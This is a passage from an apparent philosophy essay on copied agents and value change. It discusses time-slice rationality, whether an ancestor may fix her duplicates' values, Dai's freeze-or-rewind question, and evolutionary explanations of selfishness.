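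Time-slice rationality also has a drawback, which is more serious for values than for beliefs. Hedden imagines Fickle Frank, a physicist who changes his mind about quantum mechanics several times a day without new evidence. Hedden can still criticise Frank, because he thinks that any body of evidence supports exactly one set of beliefs, so Frank must be wrong most of the time. But he doubts that the same is true of preferences, since rationality does not dictate whether to prefer chocolate or vanilla ice cream. A person whose concern jumped from one copy to the other every hour might then be rational at every moment. Anyone who finds that hard to accept will want at least some requirements that span time. Podgorski (2016) goes further and endorses a purely diachronic approach, in which the norms of rationality apply to processes. For duplicates, such an account would have to explain how a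 process that starts in one person can create requirements for two people.

### Overriding the successors

If the copies are separate agents, the ancestor may also lack moral authority over them. In the discussion of Christiano's 2022 essay, the participant who raised the charge of brainwashing argued that altruism means helping people with what they care about, not what we would like them to care about. In his view, someone who blocks access to birth control to save others from sin is not being kind to them. He added that if agents make a habit of fixing one another's values, everyone has to guard against everyone else.

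Christiano accepted most of this. He was inclined to be generous even towards the changes in human values over past millennia, because we could have been the people whose values others wanted to prevent, but he was cautious about sufficiently new kinds of change. He replied that in cases like duplication, the earlier values are a fair compromise among the possible successors.

The reply works only if the ancestor is impartial. Suppose she is fonder of the copy in room 1, which will keep her house, and fixes weights of 0.9 on *w*₁ and 0.1 on *w*₂. The copy in room 2 then gives and ends up with 0 units, while the copy in room 1 takes and ends up with 3. The copy in room 2 would have had 1 unit if she hadn't fixed the weights, so it no longer has any reason to accept her values as a compromise.

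The reply also covers only cases where the copies' concern narrows, not cases where their tastes change. If one copy later enters a monastery and comes to love silence, the ancestor's tastes were not a compromise between the monk's and his twin's. But the ancestor can fix whom her successors care about without fixing what is good for each of them. Copy-symmetric utility could count silence as part of the monk's welfare, which would give his twin a reason to help him find it.

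Christiano had written of a compromise among all the copies that split off after the agent's choice. Dai noticed that if the agent fixes its values, those copies all agree and have nothing to compromise over. The parties must be the copies that would have existed if the agent had done nothing, and Dai asked what justified consulting them. This also weakens the charge of brainwashing, because the selfish copies never come to exist. An ancestor who acts in the evening therefore doesn't change the mind of anyone who already disagrees with her.

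### Freeze, rewind or leave alone?

In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Dai raised the question of whether an agent that has already narrowed its concern should freeze its values, so that they narrow no further, or rewind them to an earlier point. His narrowing agent starts by caring about everyone. The table shows what it could become on waking in room 1, if it alone has buttons and can also give 2 units to a stranger.

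| What it does to its values | Whom it values | Gives to the other copy | Gives to a stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freezes them in the morning | Itself | No | No |
| Rewinds them to the evening | Both copies | Yes | No |
| Rewinds them to before its first observation | Everyone | Yes | Yes |

All three results are stable once the agent has adopted them, so stability gives no reason to prefer one over another. The agent can't settle the choice by consulting its own values either, because at each moment it would choose to freeze whatever it values then.

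This is awkward for the ancestor in Armstrong's argument because, if she is an agent of this kind, her concern for exactly two people results from earlier narrowing. She can complain that her copies will stop caring about each other, but an earlier self could complain in the same way that she stopped caring about strangers. To rewind to the evening and no further, she needs a reason to stop there. Dai observed that an agent who rewinds all the way is no longer selfish.

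An AI of this design would freeze its values, but Dai argued that people judge themselves by something he called "normativity" or "philosophy", which he admitted was mysterious. A person can conclude that it was a mistake to let observations change her values, even though correcting the mistake looks bad by her present values. She might also do nothing. Dai did not say which choice was right, but he suggested that someone could defend keeping an "irrational" decision theory by saying that she values having one that isn't too alien. She would accept losing units to rivalry in order to stay recognisably herself.

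### Explaining a value and justifying it

Armstrong's post also explains why people are selfish at all. A gene does better if the person carrying it protects her future self, who will carry it too. Her identical twin also carries it, but her choices usually affect her own future much more than her twin's. Natural selection therefore made people care especially strongly about their own future selves. A commenter on Dai's essay offered a simpler explanation, that each of us is connected only to our own nervous system and feels only our own pleasures and pains.

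Either explanation could be correct without showing that anyone should be selfish. Armstrong's also depends on a condition that fails in the two rooms, where each copy can do more for the other than for itself. A person has no duty to want what would spread her genes, and she can go on caring only about herself without misunderstanding biology. So even though giving serves the genes at least as well as taking, it doesn't follow that a copy should give.

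Similarly, the present-moment agent's death does not refute her values. Selection explains why we never meet anyone like her. Her fate gives anyone who already cares about living until next week an excellent reason not to become like her, but she could not recognise that reason. If competition among copied minds one day made self-sacrificing copies common, that would be evidence that their values spread well. A selfish copy could accept all of this evidence and still ask why it should share those values.
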